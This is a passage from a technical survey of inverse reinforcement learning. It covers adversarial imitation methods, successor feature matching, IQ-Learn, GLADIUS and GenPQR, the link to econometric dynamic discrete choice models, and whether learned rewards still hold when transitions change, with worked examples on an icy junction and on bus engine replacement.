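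Training can also be unstable, because the policy is trained on a reward that changes whenever the discriminator does. According to *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024), adversarial methods often need remedies such as penalties on the discriminator's gradient, special optimisers and careful tuning.

Kostrikov and colleagues found a further problem in the reward. Since −log(1 − D) is never negative, it can reward the agent just for surviving longer, whatever the discriminator has learned. In their example, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. The learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1 and to 2 again before reaching the goal. The best discriminator for this learner gives a reward of 0.69 for each move from 1 to 2, 0 for going back and 1.10 for reaching the goal. With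 γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 1.78 and the learner's has 2.44, so the learner has an incentive to keep looping between states 1 and 2.

The alternative reward log D is never positive, so it pushes the agent to end the episode as soon as possible. Either bias can make a method look better than it is. Gleave and Toyer cite the simulated hopping robot, which behaves quite competently if it receives a fixed positive reward until it falls over. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the learner inferred anything from the demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues solve the problem by treating the end of an episode as a state with its own learned reward. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing methods on episodes of fixed length.

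### Old experience and better starting points

GAIL discards each batch of experience after one update. Kostrikov and colleagues' Discriminator-Actor-Critic stores every transition in a replay buffer and uses it to train both the discriminator and the policy. This reduced the number of interactions with the environment by a factor of 10 on average.

The discriminator then compares the expert with all past versions of the policy as well as the current one. Suppose the expert takes the short road 73% of the time, and half of the buffer comes from an early policy that took it 50% of the time and half from the current policy. The buffer matches the expert when the current policy takes the short road 96% of the time. The error shrinks as newer experience fills the buffer, but it may not disappear.

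Importance weights would correct the mismatch. Guided cost learning can calculate them because the transition probabilities cancel in a ratio of whole trajectories. They do not cancel in the ratio that Discriminator-Actor-Critic would need, which compares how often two policies visit a state-action pair. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore left the weights out and found the algorithm worked well anyway. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) calls this omission a fundamental problem because successful imitation is no longer guaranteed, especially when the buffer differs greatly from the current policy.

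A replay buffer lets the agent learn more from each step but does not help it find rewarding states. Starting some episodes in states from the demonstrations does help, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* proposed in 2023. This is easy in a simulator, but on a real robot somebody has to put the arm and the objects into the right positions each time.

### Feature matching without an adversary

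Jain and colleagues go back to feature expectations, but they let the learner construct the features and do without a discriminator. Their method, successor feature matching, relies on the successor features ψ(s,a), which are the expected discounted totals of some base features φ from a given state and action onwards. The learner can estimate them from observed transitions in much the same way as Q-values, with features in place of the reward:

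ψ(s,a) ≈ φ(s) + γ ψ(s′,a′).

An adversary would look for the reward weights, up to some maximum length, that make the expert look best compared with the learner. For linear rewards no search is necessary, because the best weights point in the direction of

expert's feature expectations − learner's feature expectations.

An action's value under these weights is their dot product with ψ(s,a), so the learner can improve its policy without training a separate value network.

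At the original icy junction, with the goal, the ditch and the long road as features, the expert's feature expectations are (0.927, 0.073, 0.27). A learner that takes each road half the time has (0.95, 0.05, 0.5). Used as reward weights, the difference, (−0.023, 0.023, −0.23), mainly penalises the long road. It makes the short road better by about 0.23, so the learner takes it more often. But the weights also give a small bonus for landing in the ditch, and they are all zero once the learner takes the short road 73% of the time, as the expert does. They are therefore a correction to the learner's current policy, not an estimate of what the expert wants.

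Jain and colleagues' method can reuse old experience with less trouble than Discriminator-Actor-Critic. It estimates the learner's feature expectations from differences of the form ψ(s,a) − γψ(s′,a′). Along a trajectory, these differences cancel except for the first term, regardless of which past policy collected the data, so the learner can use its replay buffer without importance weights.

The base features come from a network that trains alongside the policy. Jain and colleagues tried six versions of this network, including one with fixed random weights and one that learns to compress and reconstruct the state. The best results came from features that help predict the next state from the current state and action. This version estimates a transition model, but only to learn good features, not to plan. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that there is generally no way to ensure in advance that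 the learned features can express the expert's reward.

Jain and colleagues tested successor feature matching on 10 simulated control tasks. For each task, the method had a single demonstration containing the expert's states but not its actions. All episodes had the same length, so the agent could not gain by ending them early or late. After a million steps of practice, its average score, on a scale from a random policy to the expert, was 16% higher than that of the competing methods. These included behaviour cloning, which did have the expert's actions, and several adversarial methods. With a weaker policy optimiser, successor feature matching did almost as well, while the adversarial methods got worse. Jain and colleagues had to write one of the competing methods themselves and adapt another. The demonstrations also came from trained agents, which are more consistent than people. The method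 still has to find rewarding states by exploration, and they suggest combining it with starting episodes from the expert's states.

### The methods in 2026

GAIL's objective is still in use ten years later. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a study of imitation among several agents, states it in its original form, a Jensen–Shannon divergence between occupancy measures with an entropy term. Rawat and Rust list adversarial methods among the approaches that let IRL scale to large problems. However, the Google Maps system had a known road graph and hand-chosen features, so it needed none of the methods described here.

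The MPAIL2 experiments show that this kind of training is now practical on real robots. MPAIL2 compares demonstrations with experience much as GAIL does, but it also learns from camera images without a pretrained network, which Finn and colleagues could not do in 2016. It relies on its world model to do so, which means the practical gains have come from estimating the transitions well rather than avoiding them.

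Progress is less clear for learners that cannot interact with the environment. ValueDICE adapts occupancy matching to a fixed dataset, but according to a 2022 analysis cited by Kang, its advantage over a strong version of behaviour cloning comes entirely from network design and regularisation. Kang also stresses that better imitation does not bring GAIL any closer to the expert's reward. Recovering a reward requires an additional assumption, such as already knowing the reward of one action in every state.

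## Can value learning recover the reward from recorded transitions alone?

Guided cost learning and GAIL run the learner's policy and compare the result with the demonstrations. A learner with a fixed dataset cannot do this, but it can work backwards from the expert's choices. The choices show how much more the expert values one action than another, and the recorded next states show what followed. If the learner can work out the expert's action values from this evidence, it can subtract the value of what comes next from them to get the reward.

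### From choices to values to rewards

For a softmax expert, log π(a | s) equals Q(s,a) − V(s). Comparing two actions in the same state removes V(s):

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = log π(a | s) − log π(b | s).

At the icy junction, the expert takes the short road on 73% of trips and the long road on 27%, so the short road is worth log(0.73/0.27), or 1, more than the long one. The learner needs no transition model or reward features for this step, only a classifier that predicts the expert's next action. Rearranging the soft Bellman equation then gives the reward:

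r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′) | s,a].

However, the expert's choices determine only the differences between action values in each state. Adding any number c(s) to the values of all actions in a state leaves the policy unchanged but alters the reward, by the kind of potential-based shaping described earlier. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which the learner takes log π(a | s) as the reward. This reward reproduces the expert's behaviour perfectly, whatever the expert wants. Its exponentials add up to 1 in every state, so every state has a soft value of log 1 = 0 and future states add nothing to the action values. At the junction, the reward is −0.31 for the short road and −1.31 for the long one.

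### The same model in econometrics

Econometricians had worked on this problem since the 1980s as dynamic discrete choice. Rust (1987) modeled when the maintenance manager of a bus company replaces an engine. In such models, each action gives the agent the reward r(s,a) plus a shock that only the agent sees, and the agent always picks the best action given the shocks. The shocks usually follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right.

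If independent Gumbel shocks with mean zero and unit scale are added to the values Q(s,a), then action a has the highest total with probability exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,b), and the expected value of the highest total is log Σ exp Q(s,b). These are the softmax policy and the soft value of maximum causal entropy IRL. Kang proves that the econometric model and maximum causal entropy IRL have the same action values, policy and distribution of trajectories, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them. They differ in how they explain why an expert sometimes chooses an action with a lower Q(s,a). In IRL the expert chooses partly at random, while in the econometric model the expert chooses the best action given shocks that the data don't record.

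The two fields also use the reward for different purposes. IRL researchers mostly use it to train agents, and econometricians mostly use it to predict the effects of untried changes. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the high tax on new cars had varied too little for a purely statistical forecast. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated Danish car owners' preferences and then simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could raise revenue, cut emissions and leave most citizens better off. For such a forecast, the estimated reward has to predict behaviour under new conditions as well as explain current behaviour.

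### One known reward in each state

The usual remedy in econometrics is to assume that the reward of one action in every state is already known. This is often called the anchor action, and a typical choice is doing nothing, with a reward of zero. Let a₀ be the anchor action and r₀(s) its known reward. Since V(s) = Q(s,a₀) − log π(a₀ | s), the soft Bellman equation for this action becomes

V(s) = r₀(s) − log π(a₀ | s) + γ E[V(s′) | s,a₀].

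The equation is linear in V and has exactly one solution, and every term except V is known or observable. Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that this determines the whole reward, given the policy, the transition model and the discount factor.

Suppose a manager decides each month whether to keep or replace an engine, which is either new or worn. Replacement has a known reward of −2 and always leads to a new engine. If the manager keeps a new engine, it is worn the next month with probability 0.2, while a worn engine stays worn. The manager replaces 10% of new engines and 50% of worn ones. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

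| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| V(new) | −2 − log 0.1 + 0.9 V(new) | 3.03 |
| V(worn) | −2 − log 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.03 | 1.42 |
| Q(new, keep) | 3.03 + log 0.9 | 2.92 |
| Q(worn, keep) | 1.42 + log 0.5 | 0.72 |
| r(new, keep) | 2.92 − 0.9 × (0.8 × 3.03 + 0.2 × 1.42) | 0.49 |
| r(worn, keep) | 0.72 − 0.9 × 1.42 | −0.55 |

A month with a new engine is therefore worth about 1.04 more than a month with a worn one.

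Kang calls the known reward a normalisation rather than a restriction because it does not limit which behaviour the model can represent, but the assumed value can still be wrong. If the true reward for replacement is −3 in both states, every reward in the table falls by 1 and comparisons between them are unaffected. If it is −3 only for worn engines, because they are harder to remove, the reward for keeping a new engine rises to 0.67 and the reward for keeping a worn one falls to −0.65. A learner that assumes −2 throughout still fits the manager's behaviour exactly, but it underestimates the difference in reward between keeping a new engine and keeping a worn one by about a fifth.

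The assumption is also strong in the icy junction example. A car in the ditch has only one available action, so knowing the reward for one action in that state means knowing d, which we tried to infer in earlier sections.

Choices also do not determine the scale of the reward. Doubling all the rewards and the shocks leaves behaviour unchanged. Researchers fix the scale by convention, so a reward of −0.55 is meaningful only relative to the typical size of a shock.

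### What Rust's and Hotz and Miller's methods need

Rust's algorithm tries reward parameters in an outer loop and solves the soft Bellman equation for each candidate, as the inner loop of IRL does. This becomes unworkable with several continuous state variables, because a grid with 100 points for each of five variables has 10 billion states.

In 1993, Hotz and Miller avoided the repeated solving by first estimating the choice probabilities and using them to obtain differences in value. If one action's reward is known, the learner can then find V by simulation. It starts in a state, takes that action at every step, and adds up the discounted terms r₀ − log π. It takes the action even where the expert rarely would, because the equation for V uses the transitions under that action, not under the expert's policy.

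The simulation needs a transition model. This model is hard to estimate when the state has many dimensions, and its errors accumulate over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. Kang regards Offline ML-IRL, the model-based method described earlier, as essentially a neural version of this approach with a penalty for uncertainty.

### Observed next states and the double-sampling problem

Temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, replaces the average E[V(s′)] with V(s′) at the one recorded next state. This estimate is noisy for any single record but correct on average.

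The trouble starts when the learner squares the error. Suppose the next value is 0 or 10 with equal chance. The correct prediction is 5, but it misses by 5 every time, so it scores a squared error of 25. In general,

average squared error = (prediction − correct average)² + γ² × variance of V(s′).

The learner estimates the next values too, so it can reduce the error by making them more alike. If those values were fixed, the variance would be a harmless constant. In an example with no discounting, state A leads to B or C with equal probability. B ends the episode with a payoff of 0, and C ends it with a payoff of 10. A learner that minimises the total squared error over all the steps arrives at the estimates in the second row below.

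| | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) | Squared error per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 5 | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| Values with the smallest error | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |

The wrong values score better, and more data would not change this. In IRL, errors in the values carry over to the reward.

This is called the double-sampling problem because two independent next states for the same state and action would solve it. The learner could multiply the two errors instead of squaring one, and for a correct prediction the product averages to zero. But a recording contains only one outcome of each decision, and in a large state space the same state rarely recurs. In a deterministic environment the variance is zero and the problem disappears.

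Ordinary temporal-difference updates avoid the bias by treating the next value as a fixed target and adjusting only the prediction. In the example they would find 5, 0 and 10. But they can diverge if the learner uses function approximation and the data come from a different policy than the one it is evaluating. Kang gives an example with two states and no rewards, so all values should be zero. State 1 leads to state 2, which leads back to itself. The learner represents the values as θ and 2θ, and γ is 0.99. The target for state 1 is 0.99 × 2θ = 1.98θ, which is further from zero than θ, so updates from state 1 move θ away from zero. Updates from state 2 pull θ back, but if 99% of the data come from state 1, they are too rare to stop it from growing. With a step size of 0.1, θ grows about a hundredfold in 50 average updates.

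### The temporal-difference estimators of Adusumilli and Eckardt

Adusumilli and Eckardt applied these updates to dynamic discrete choice in a paper first circulated in 2019. They still use a reward with few parameters, but estimate the value terms in Hotz and Miller's method from observed pairs of successive states, without a transition model. Kang's version, in which one action's reward is known, uses only the records where the expert took that action.

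One of their two estimators expresses the value as a weighted sum of basis functions and updates the weights after each record. The runaway described above can occur here because states appear in the expert's data with different frequencies than they would if an agent always took the known-reward action. In the engine example, that agent would see only new engines after the first month, whereas in the long run about 64% of the engines the manager replaces are worn.

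The other estimator, approximate value iteration, freezes the current estimate of V and computes a target r₀ − log π + γV(s′) for each record. It then fits a new estimate to these targets by ordinary regression and repeats. The targets are fixed within each round, so there is no double-sampling bias. The estimates may still not converge, and if they do, they reach the true V only if the chosen family of functions contains it. A target network, the standard way to stabilise deep reinforcement learning, does not remove these limitations. Kang shows that if the learner trains fully between updates of the target network, the first estimator becomes approximate value iteration.

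### IQ-Learn

IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, learns a single Q-function and reads both the policy and the reward from it. For any Q, the inversion defines a reward r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′) | s,a], under which Q satisfies the soft Bellman equation by construction. In the form that Kang analyses, the method looks for the Q that maximises

E_expert[r_Q(s,a)] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)] − λ E_expert[r_Q(s,a)²/4].

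The first term favours rewards that are high where the expert goes, the second subtracts the value of the starting state, and the third keeps the reward from growing without limit.

Along the expert's trajectories, the discounted sum of V(s) − γV(s′) cancels except for V(s₀), so the first two terms together equal the average of Q(s,a) − V(s). This difference is log π(a | s), the log-likelihood of the expert's action. Without its penalty, IQ-Learn therefore has the same objective as behaviour cloning with a softmax policy. Adding c(s) to Q(s,a) for every action in a state does not change these terms, so only the penalty determines which of the many rewards that fit is recovered.

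The penalty shrinks the learned rewards, whether or not smaller values are correct. Suppose the choice of road is a single decision, with true rewards of 9 for the short road and 8 for the long one. With a very light penalty, the learner assigns them 0.27 and −0.73, because these values have the right difference and the smallest average square over the expert's trips. The learner then predicts the choice of road perfectly. But if drivers can also stay at home for a reward of 0, the learned rewards imply that they do so 36% of the time, while the true rewards imply about once in 11,000 days.

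The double-sampling problem also returns if the learner computes the penalty from single recorded next states, because the penalty squares a quantity that contains V(s′). When transitions are random, the penalty then discourages differences between the values of possible next states as well as large rewards.

In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022), Zeng, Li and colleagues accepted that IQ-Learn imitates experts effectively but argued that it recovers the reward less accurately. A trained Q-network satisfies the soft Bellman equation only approximately, and the reward derived from it depends on the transitions of the training environment. They therefore considered that reward unsuitable for predicting behaviour under other dynamics. Their own method, like the later Offline ML-IRL, keeps a separate reward network and improves the policy by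 one step between reward updates. After K rounds, the average squared gradient of the likelihood is of order 1/√K. However, each round requires a new trajectory from the current policy, so the learner needs access to the environment or a model of it.

### A second network for the expected next value

GLADIUS, which Kang, Yoganarasimhan and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a known-reward action and removes the double-sampling bias explicitly. One network estimates Q, and a second network, ζ(s,a), estimates the expected next value E[V(s′) | s,a]. The Q-network minimises the average of

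−log π(a | s) + 1[a = a₀] × {[r₀(s) + γV(s′) − Q(s,a)]² − γ²[V(s′) − ζ(s,a)]²}.

The log-likelihood term determines the differences in value between actions. The terms in braces determine the level of the values and apply only to records of the action whose reward is known. The first is the biased squared error, and the second subtracts an estimate of the variance that causes the bias.

In the example with states A, B and C, the second network learns to predict 5 from state A. The correct values then have a corrected error of 25 − 25 = 0. The distorted values, 2.5 and 7.5, have a variance of 6.25, so their error at A also cancels. But they still differ from the payoffs at B and C, which gives them a corrected error of 6.25, so the correct values now have the lower error.

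Training alternates between a regression step that moves the second network towards V(s′), using records of all actions, and a step that updates the Q-network on the loss above. After training, the learner computes the reward as Q(s,a) − γζ(s,a), without fitting a transition model.

The second network's predictions must stay accurate as the first network changes. If it still predicted 3 in the example, the learner would subtract an average of 29 instead of 25, and the correct values would have an error of −4. The Q-network could then lower its loss by moving the next values away from the outdated prediction.

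Kang proves that with unlimited data, every minimum of the ideal objective gives the correct Q and reward wherever the expert's data reach. The guarantee that training converges relies on a condition that is weaker than convexity but still prevents training from getting stuck at bad solutions. Kang shows that this condition holds for linear models whose features are sufficiently independent on the data, and for very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. Practical networks may not fit either case. Kang's criticisms of the other methods are mathematical and easy to check, but Kang is also GLADIUS's lead author, so an independent comparison would be useful.

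Values can be inaccurate even when the Bellman error is small. Rawat and Rust note that adding a constant C to the correct values produces an error of only (1 − γ)C. With γ = 0.99, values that are all 10 too high produce a Bellman error of just 0.1. This matters less for IRL than for other uses of the values, because the inferred reward is also wrong by only 0.1.

### Classification followed by regression

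Klein and colleagues proposed two early methods that split the inversion into separate problems for standard software. In 2012 they trained a classifier on estimates of the expert's feature expectations after each action and used its weights as reward weights. In 2013 they removed the need for these estimates. They trained a classifier to score each action, treated the scores as action values, and subtracted the discounted score of the next recorded step to get rewards. A regression then extended these rewards to other states. Neither method solves an MDP. However, the level of a classifier's scores in each state is arbitrary, so the 2013 method recovers a reward that explains the expert's behavior but may not be the expert's own.

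GenPQR, the method of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, adds the missing normalisation. It generalises the known-reward action by requiring the average reward in each state, weighted by some reference policy μ, to equal a given number g(s). If μ always picks the same action, that action's reward is known, as before. If μ is uniform and g is zero, the rewards in each state must add up to zero, which can be more natural when no action has an obvious reward.

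After a classifier has estimated log π, the learner solves

Q̃(s,a) = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γ E[Σₐ′ μ(a′ | s′) Q̃(s′,a′)]

and obtains the reward as

r(s,a) = Q̃(s,a) − Σₐ′ μ(a′ | s) Q̃(s,a′) + g(s).

The equation for Q̃ is the ordinary one for evaluating a fixed policy μ, with log π − g in place of a reward. It contains no maximum or log-sum-exponential, so any existing method for evaluating a policy from recorded data can solve it. The paper mainly uses fitted Q-evaluation, which repeats a regression on frozen targets, like approximate value iteration. For the bus engines, it leads to the same rewards of 0.49 and −0.55.

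Up to constants and logarithms, the error in the recovered reward is at most of the order of

√(C₁C₂)/(1 − γ) × [ε + √(d_Q/n) + √(d_π/(p n))].

Here n is the number of recorded transitions, d_Q and d_π measure the flexibility of the regression and the classifier, and ε measures how far the regression's functions fall short of representing the targets. C₁ is the largest ratio between the probabilities that μ and the expert give to an action, C₂ compares the states and actions in the data with those that μ would reach, and p is the smallest probability of any action. If the careful driver takes the short road once in 8,000 trips, 1/√p is about 89, so the classifier's part of the bound is 89 times as large as it would be with p near 1. If the short road were chosen as the known-reward action, C₁ would be 8,000. Since C₁ is also a factor of C₂, the whole bound would be about 8,000 times as large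 as with the long road, other things being equal.

The experiments compare GenPQR with DeepPQR, a 2020 method that also relies on an action whose reward is known but estimates that action's value only from records of it. Both methods used the same estimated policy in a simulated environment with continuous states. The table shows averages over 100 runs.

| Trajectories and frequency of the known-reward action | Mean squared error of the reward, DeepPQR / GenPQR | Correlation with the true reward, DeepPQR / GenPQR |
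|---|---|---|
| 200, rare (16%) | 2.60 / 0.91 | 0.46 / 0.66 |
| 1,000, rare (16%) | 1.48 / 0.76 | 0.61 / 0.73 |
| 2,500, common (25%) | 0.70 / 0.60 | 0.73 / 0.73 |

GenPQR's advantage was largest where the action with the known reward was rare, because its regression uses the records of all actions. In another test with 2,500 trajectories and 40 actions, DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. Transitions in this environment were deterministic, so the experiments did not test how well the regressions average over random outcomes.

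The general normalisation also lets a learner combine two incomplete datasets. In the experiments, one recorded states and actions but no rewards, and the other recorded states and realised rewards but no actions. The second dataset gives the average reward in each state under the expert's policy, which can serve as g if μ is the expert's policy. With 20 actions and 5,000 trajectories in the second dataset, combining them gave an error of 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with a known-reward action and 2.25 for DeepPQR.

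### Confidence intervals for what the reward implies

A health service or regulator can make little use of an inferred reward without a margin of error. Flexible classifiers and regressions smooth their data, which introduces small systematic errors that ordinary confidence intervals don't account for. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) derive a correction in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. It adds up the remaining prediction errors in the data, weighted by how much each one affects the quantity of interest. The error left after the correction depends mainly on squares and products of estimation errors, which are smaller than the errors themselves (the product of two 10% errors is 1%).

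Many questions can be answered without normalising the reward. Adding c(s) to the values, and changing the reward to match, shifts the total reward of every policy by the same amount. Differences in total reward between policies therefore stay the same, and log π can be used in place of the unknown reward. This works only under the transitions and discount factor that shaped the expert's behaviour.

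In simulations with 10,000 trajectories, the correction reduced the bias from 0.082 to 0.014 for the value of a fixed policy, and from 0.064 to 0.009 for an agent that adapts to a change in its environment. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 97.0% and 94.3% of runs, respectively. With 2,500 trajectories, they contained it in 93.7% and 90.0% of runs.

van der Laan and colleagues also re-examined two well-known economic applications. One used 731 episodes of illness among employed people in a 1987 American survey and asked what would happen if nobody could see a doctor in the first three days. With γ = 0.95, the discounted number of visits per episode fell by 0.225, with a 95% interval from 0.197 to 0.253. The other returned to Hotz and Miller's study of contraception, with 2,104 couples. Removing sterilisation as an option changed the discounted number of births by −0.004,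 with an interval from −0.019 to 0.011, because most of the couples affected switched to temporary contraception.

In both cases the estimated value of behaviour rose after an option disappeared, by about 0.38 with γ = 0.95. This rise is not evidence that people would be better off, because the measure counts the average reward of each action but leaves out the private shocks that made somebody choose the removed option. At the junction, drivers who use both roads have an average reward of 8.73. Closing the long road raises this average to 9 but lowers the drivers' value, with the shocks included, from 9.31 to 9.

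The intervals also assume a known discount factor, which recorded choices usually don't determine. Changing it can shift the estimates more than sampling error does. On the first day of illness, the estimated reward of staying home relative to going to work, without seeing a doctor in either case, was 0.18 with γ = 0.90 and 0.86 with γ = 0.99. The interval for the smaller estimate, from −0.08 to 0.43, excludes the larger one.

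### What remains of the transition model

GLADIUS and GenPQR are model-free by Rawat and Rust's definition, since neither requires the transition probabilities. They still depend on the transitions through the expected next value, which is an average over possible next states weighted by their probabilities. Because the learner averages only one function of the next state, it needs 4,000 numbers for 1,000 states and 4 actions, instead of 4 million transition probabilities.

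Many transition models produce the same expected next value. Suppose three possible next states have values of 0, 10 and 5, and the expected next value is 5. The action might lead to the first two states with equal probability, or always to the third. A second reward, under which the three states have values of 1, 1 and 0, would distinguish these cases, because the expected next value would be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

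Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, turned this observation into a general result about agents that learn action values for many rewards. For each known reward g, let M(s′,g) be the reward for reaching s′ plus the discounted value of continuing from there. The Bellman equation then says that

Σₛ′ T(s′ | s,a) M(s′,g) = Q(s,a,g).

With the Q-values fixed, this is a system of linear equations for the transition probabilities, with one equation per reward. If the environment is finite and has random transitions, using as many rewards as there are states is enough to determine all the probabilities, apart from exceptional cases. If each action can lead to only N known states, N − 1 rewards are enough. In a deterministic environment, almost any single reward is enough. Using more policies or discount factors with one reward cannot always replace using more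 rewards.

Letcher and colleagues extract the model with P-learning, an algorithm that keeps the Q-values fixed and adjusts the transition model until the Bellman equation holds. They tested it on an agent that had learned to move a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. The agent's Q-values were rough, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model had an error of only 0.00012. A policy trained only in that model could bring the joints to a target speed almost optimally, although none of the training goals involved speed. Across networks of different sizes, agents that performed better also contained more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between performance and model error.

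A model-free agent can contain a complete transition model, but an IRL learner usually does not learn enough to recover one. It typically observes one expert with one reward, and in a random environment the values fix only one average per action. P-learning also requires the rewards, which IRL is trying to find. Q alone does not determine the reward or the transitions. A learner can calculate the reward from Q if it also knows the transitions, and it can calculate the transitions from Q if it also knows enough rewards.

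In offline IRL, information about the transitions has to come from the recorded next states, and there may be none for actions the expert avoids. If the careful driver never takes the short road, a classifier might still estimate, by extrapolation, how much worse the driver considers it, but the data contain no outcomes from which to learn the road's expected next value. The second network in GLADIUS, or the regression in GenPQR, would return a number for the short road anyway, based on what it had learned about other roads.

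## Does a learned reward still hold when the transitions change?

A reward is more useful than a copied policy because an agent can plan with it under new conditions. If the ice on the short road thickens, a policy copied from old trips still sends 73% of cars across it, whereas an agent with the right reward changes its route. However, many rewards fit the old trips, and they can lead to different choices on the new ice even if the learner had the correct transitions during training.

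### Rewards that agree on one road and disagree on another

Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, uses a function Φ of the state, called a potential. The shaped reward is

r̃(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along every trajectory the potentials cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which no action can change, so optimal behaviour stays the same under any transition model.

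The trouble starts when the learner stores the reward as a function of the state and action alone. It then has to average over the next state:

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s,a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The transition model of the training environment is now part of the reward.

At the icy junction, let the potential of each state be its soft value, which is 10 at the goal, 0 in the ditch and 9.31 at the junction. After shaping, the short road gives 10 − 9.31 = 0.69 on a safe trip and −9.31 on a trip that ends in the ditch, an average of −0.31 when p = 0.9. The long road always gives −2 + 10 − 9.31 = −1.31. The final states give no further reward. Since −0.31 and −1.31 are the logarithms of 73% and 27%, the probabilities of choosing the short and long roads, the average shaped reward is the reward log π(a | s) from the previous section.

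If p falls to 0.5, the version that records outcomes gives the short road an average reward of −4.31, 3 below the long road, and correctly predicts that the expert takes it on about 5% of trips. The averaged version still gives the short road −0.31, 1 above the long road, and predicts 73%. Recording outcomes does not solve the problem in general, because the expert's choices do not show how an action's reward is divided among its outcomes.

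Shaping is also the only source of ambiguity, according to a result that Kang traces to Magnac and Thesmar. If two rewards on states and actions produce the same softmax policy under a known transition model and discount factor, they differ by a shaping term. Collecting more data from the same environment cannot distinguish them.

### A discriminator with a separate potential

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to learn the reward and the potential as separate functions. Their method is adversarial IRL, the successor to guided cost learning that judges single steps. The discriminator is

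D = exp f / (exp f + π(a | s)),

where π is the learner's current policy. Once the learner matches the expert, D is ½ everywhere, so f = log π(a | s). With an unrestricted f, the method would thus end up with the same reward that failed on the thicker ice. Fu and colleagues therefore restrict f to the form

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

In each round, the learner runs its policy, trains g and h to distinguish the expert's steps from its own, and improves the policy using log D − log(1 − D) as the reward. This reward equals f − log π(a | s), so the policy maximises the learned score f plus entropy. After training, the learner keeps g as the reward and discards h.

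Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward up to a constant if transitions are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the environment satisfies a condition they call decomposability. Kang gives a short proof. Let T(s,a) be the state that follows action a. For a softmax expert,

log π(a | s) = r(s) + γV(T(s,a)) − V(s).

Set this equal to f, and write δ for g − r and Δ for h − V. What remains is

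δ(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(T(s,a)) = 0 for every action a.

Only the last term can vary with the action, so Δ must have the same value in all states reachable from s in one step. If overlaps between these sets of successors link all the states, Δ is a constant c everywhere and δ = (1 − γ)c.

The linking condition, decomposability, fails in some simple environments. For example, suppose a piece on a chessboard must move one square up, down, left or right at every step. Each move takes it to a square of the other colour, so the successors form two unconnected groups. Adding 5 to the reward of every white square doesn't change the piece's behaviour, because every path alternates between the colours. In a new environment that lets the piece stand still, the same bonus would make it stay on white. Fu and colleagues note that one way to satisfy the condition is to let the agent stay put in every state.

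Rawat and Rust report a 2021 proof by Kim, Garg and colleagues about maximum entropy IRL in a single finite environment. It shows that the reward is strongly identifiable, meaning determined up to a constant, only if the graph of possible moves is coverable and aperiodic. Roughly, the agent must be able to reach the whole graph, and the lengths of the graph's loops must have no common factor greater than 1. The chessboard doesn't meet the second condition, because all its loops have even lengths.

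### An ant with disabled legs

The best-known test of adversarial IRL uses Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a healthy ant running forward, disabled two of its legs, and trained a new policy on the learned reward. According to Rawat and Rust, the policy that generative adversarial imitation learning had trained on the healthy ant failed completely in this test, while the reward from adversarial IRL let the disabled ant learn to crawl. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) repeats a test of this kind and explains that it is demanding because an ant with its front two legs disabled cannot rely on moving sideways and has to find a new gait.

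Later results are more mixed. *f-IRL* (2020) used Fu and colleagues' code for the environment and 16 expert trajectories but could not match the reported performance of adversarial IRL, so its comparison quotes the original figures. *oIRL* (2020) reports scores for two other changes to the ant, averaged over 100 runs. Adversarial IRL scored 134.3 when one leg was shortened, but −11.6 when all four legs were made twice as long. The two scores are not strictly comparable because different bodies allow different top speeds, but the negative score suggests that the reward gave the long-legged ant little useful guidance.

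Fu and colleagues also compared two forms of the reward in random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 for acting in one particular state. Maximum entropy IRL recovered the true reward when it learned a state-only reward. The transitions were random, so recovering the reward does not always require deterministic transitions, but this test used exact planning and no discriminator.

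### Random outcomes and rewards for actions

The target log π(a | s) does not depend on the next state, but f does, through h(s′). Kang points out that when transitions are random, there may therefore be no g and h that fit exactly. At the icy junction an exact fit exists, but it gives the wrong reward. If the long road has its own state, the true reward depends only on the state: 10 at the goal, 0 in the ditch and −2 on the long road. For a perfectly trained discriminator, f must be −0.31 whenever the expert takes the short road, whether or not the car arrives safely, so h must be equal at the goal and in the ditch. Only one action is available in each of these final states, so f must be log 1 = 0 in both, which makes g equal there too. Adversarial IRL thus learns the same wrong reward as relative entropy IRL, in which the ditch is as good as the goal and the long road has a penalty of 1.

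Zhan, Wu and colleagues proposed a repair in 2024, which replaces h(s′) with its expected value under an estimated transition model. The learner then needs a transition model again. The repair also leaves some ambiguity, as Kang explains. At the junction, the corrected equations reduce to

0.1 × (goal − ditch) + long road = −1,

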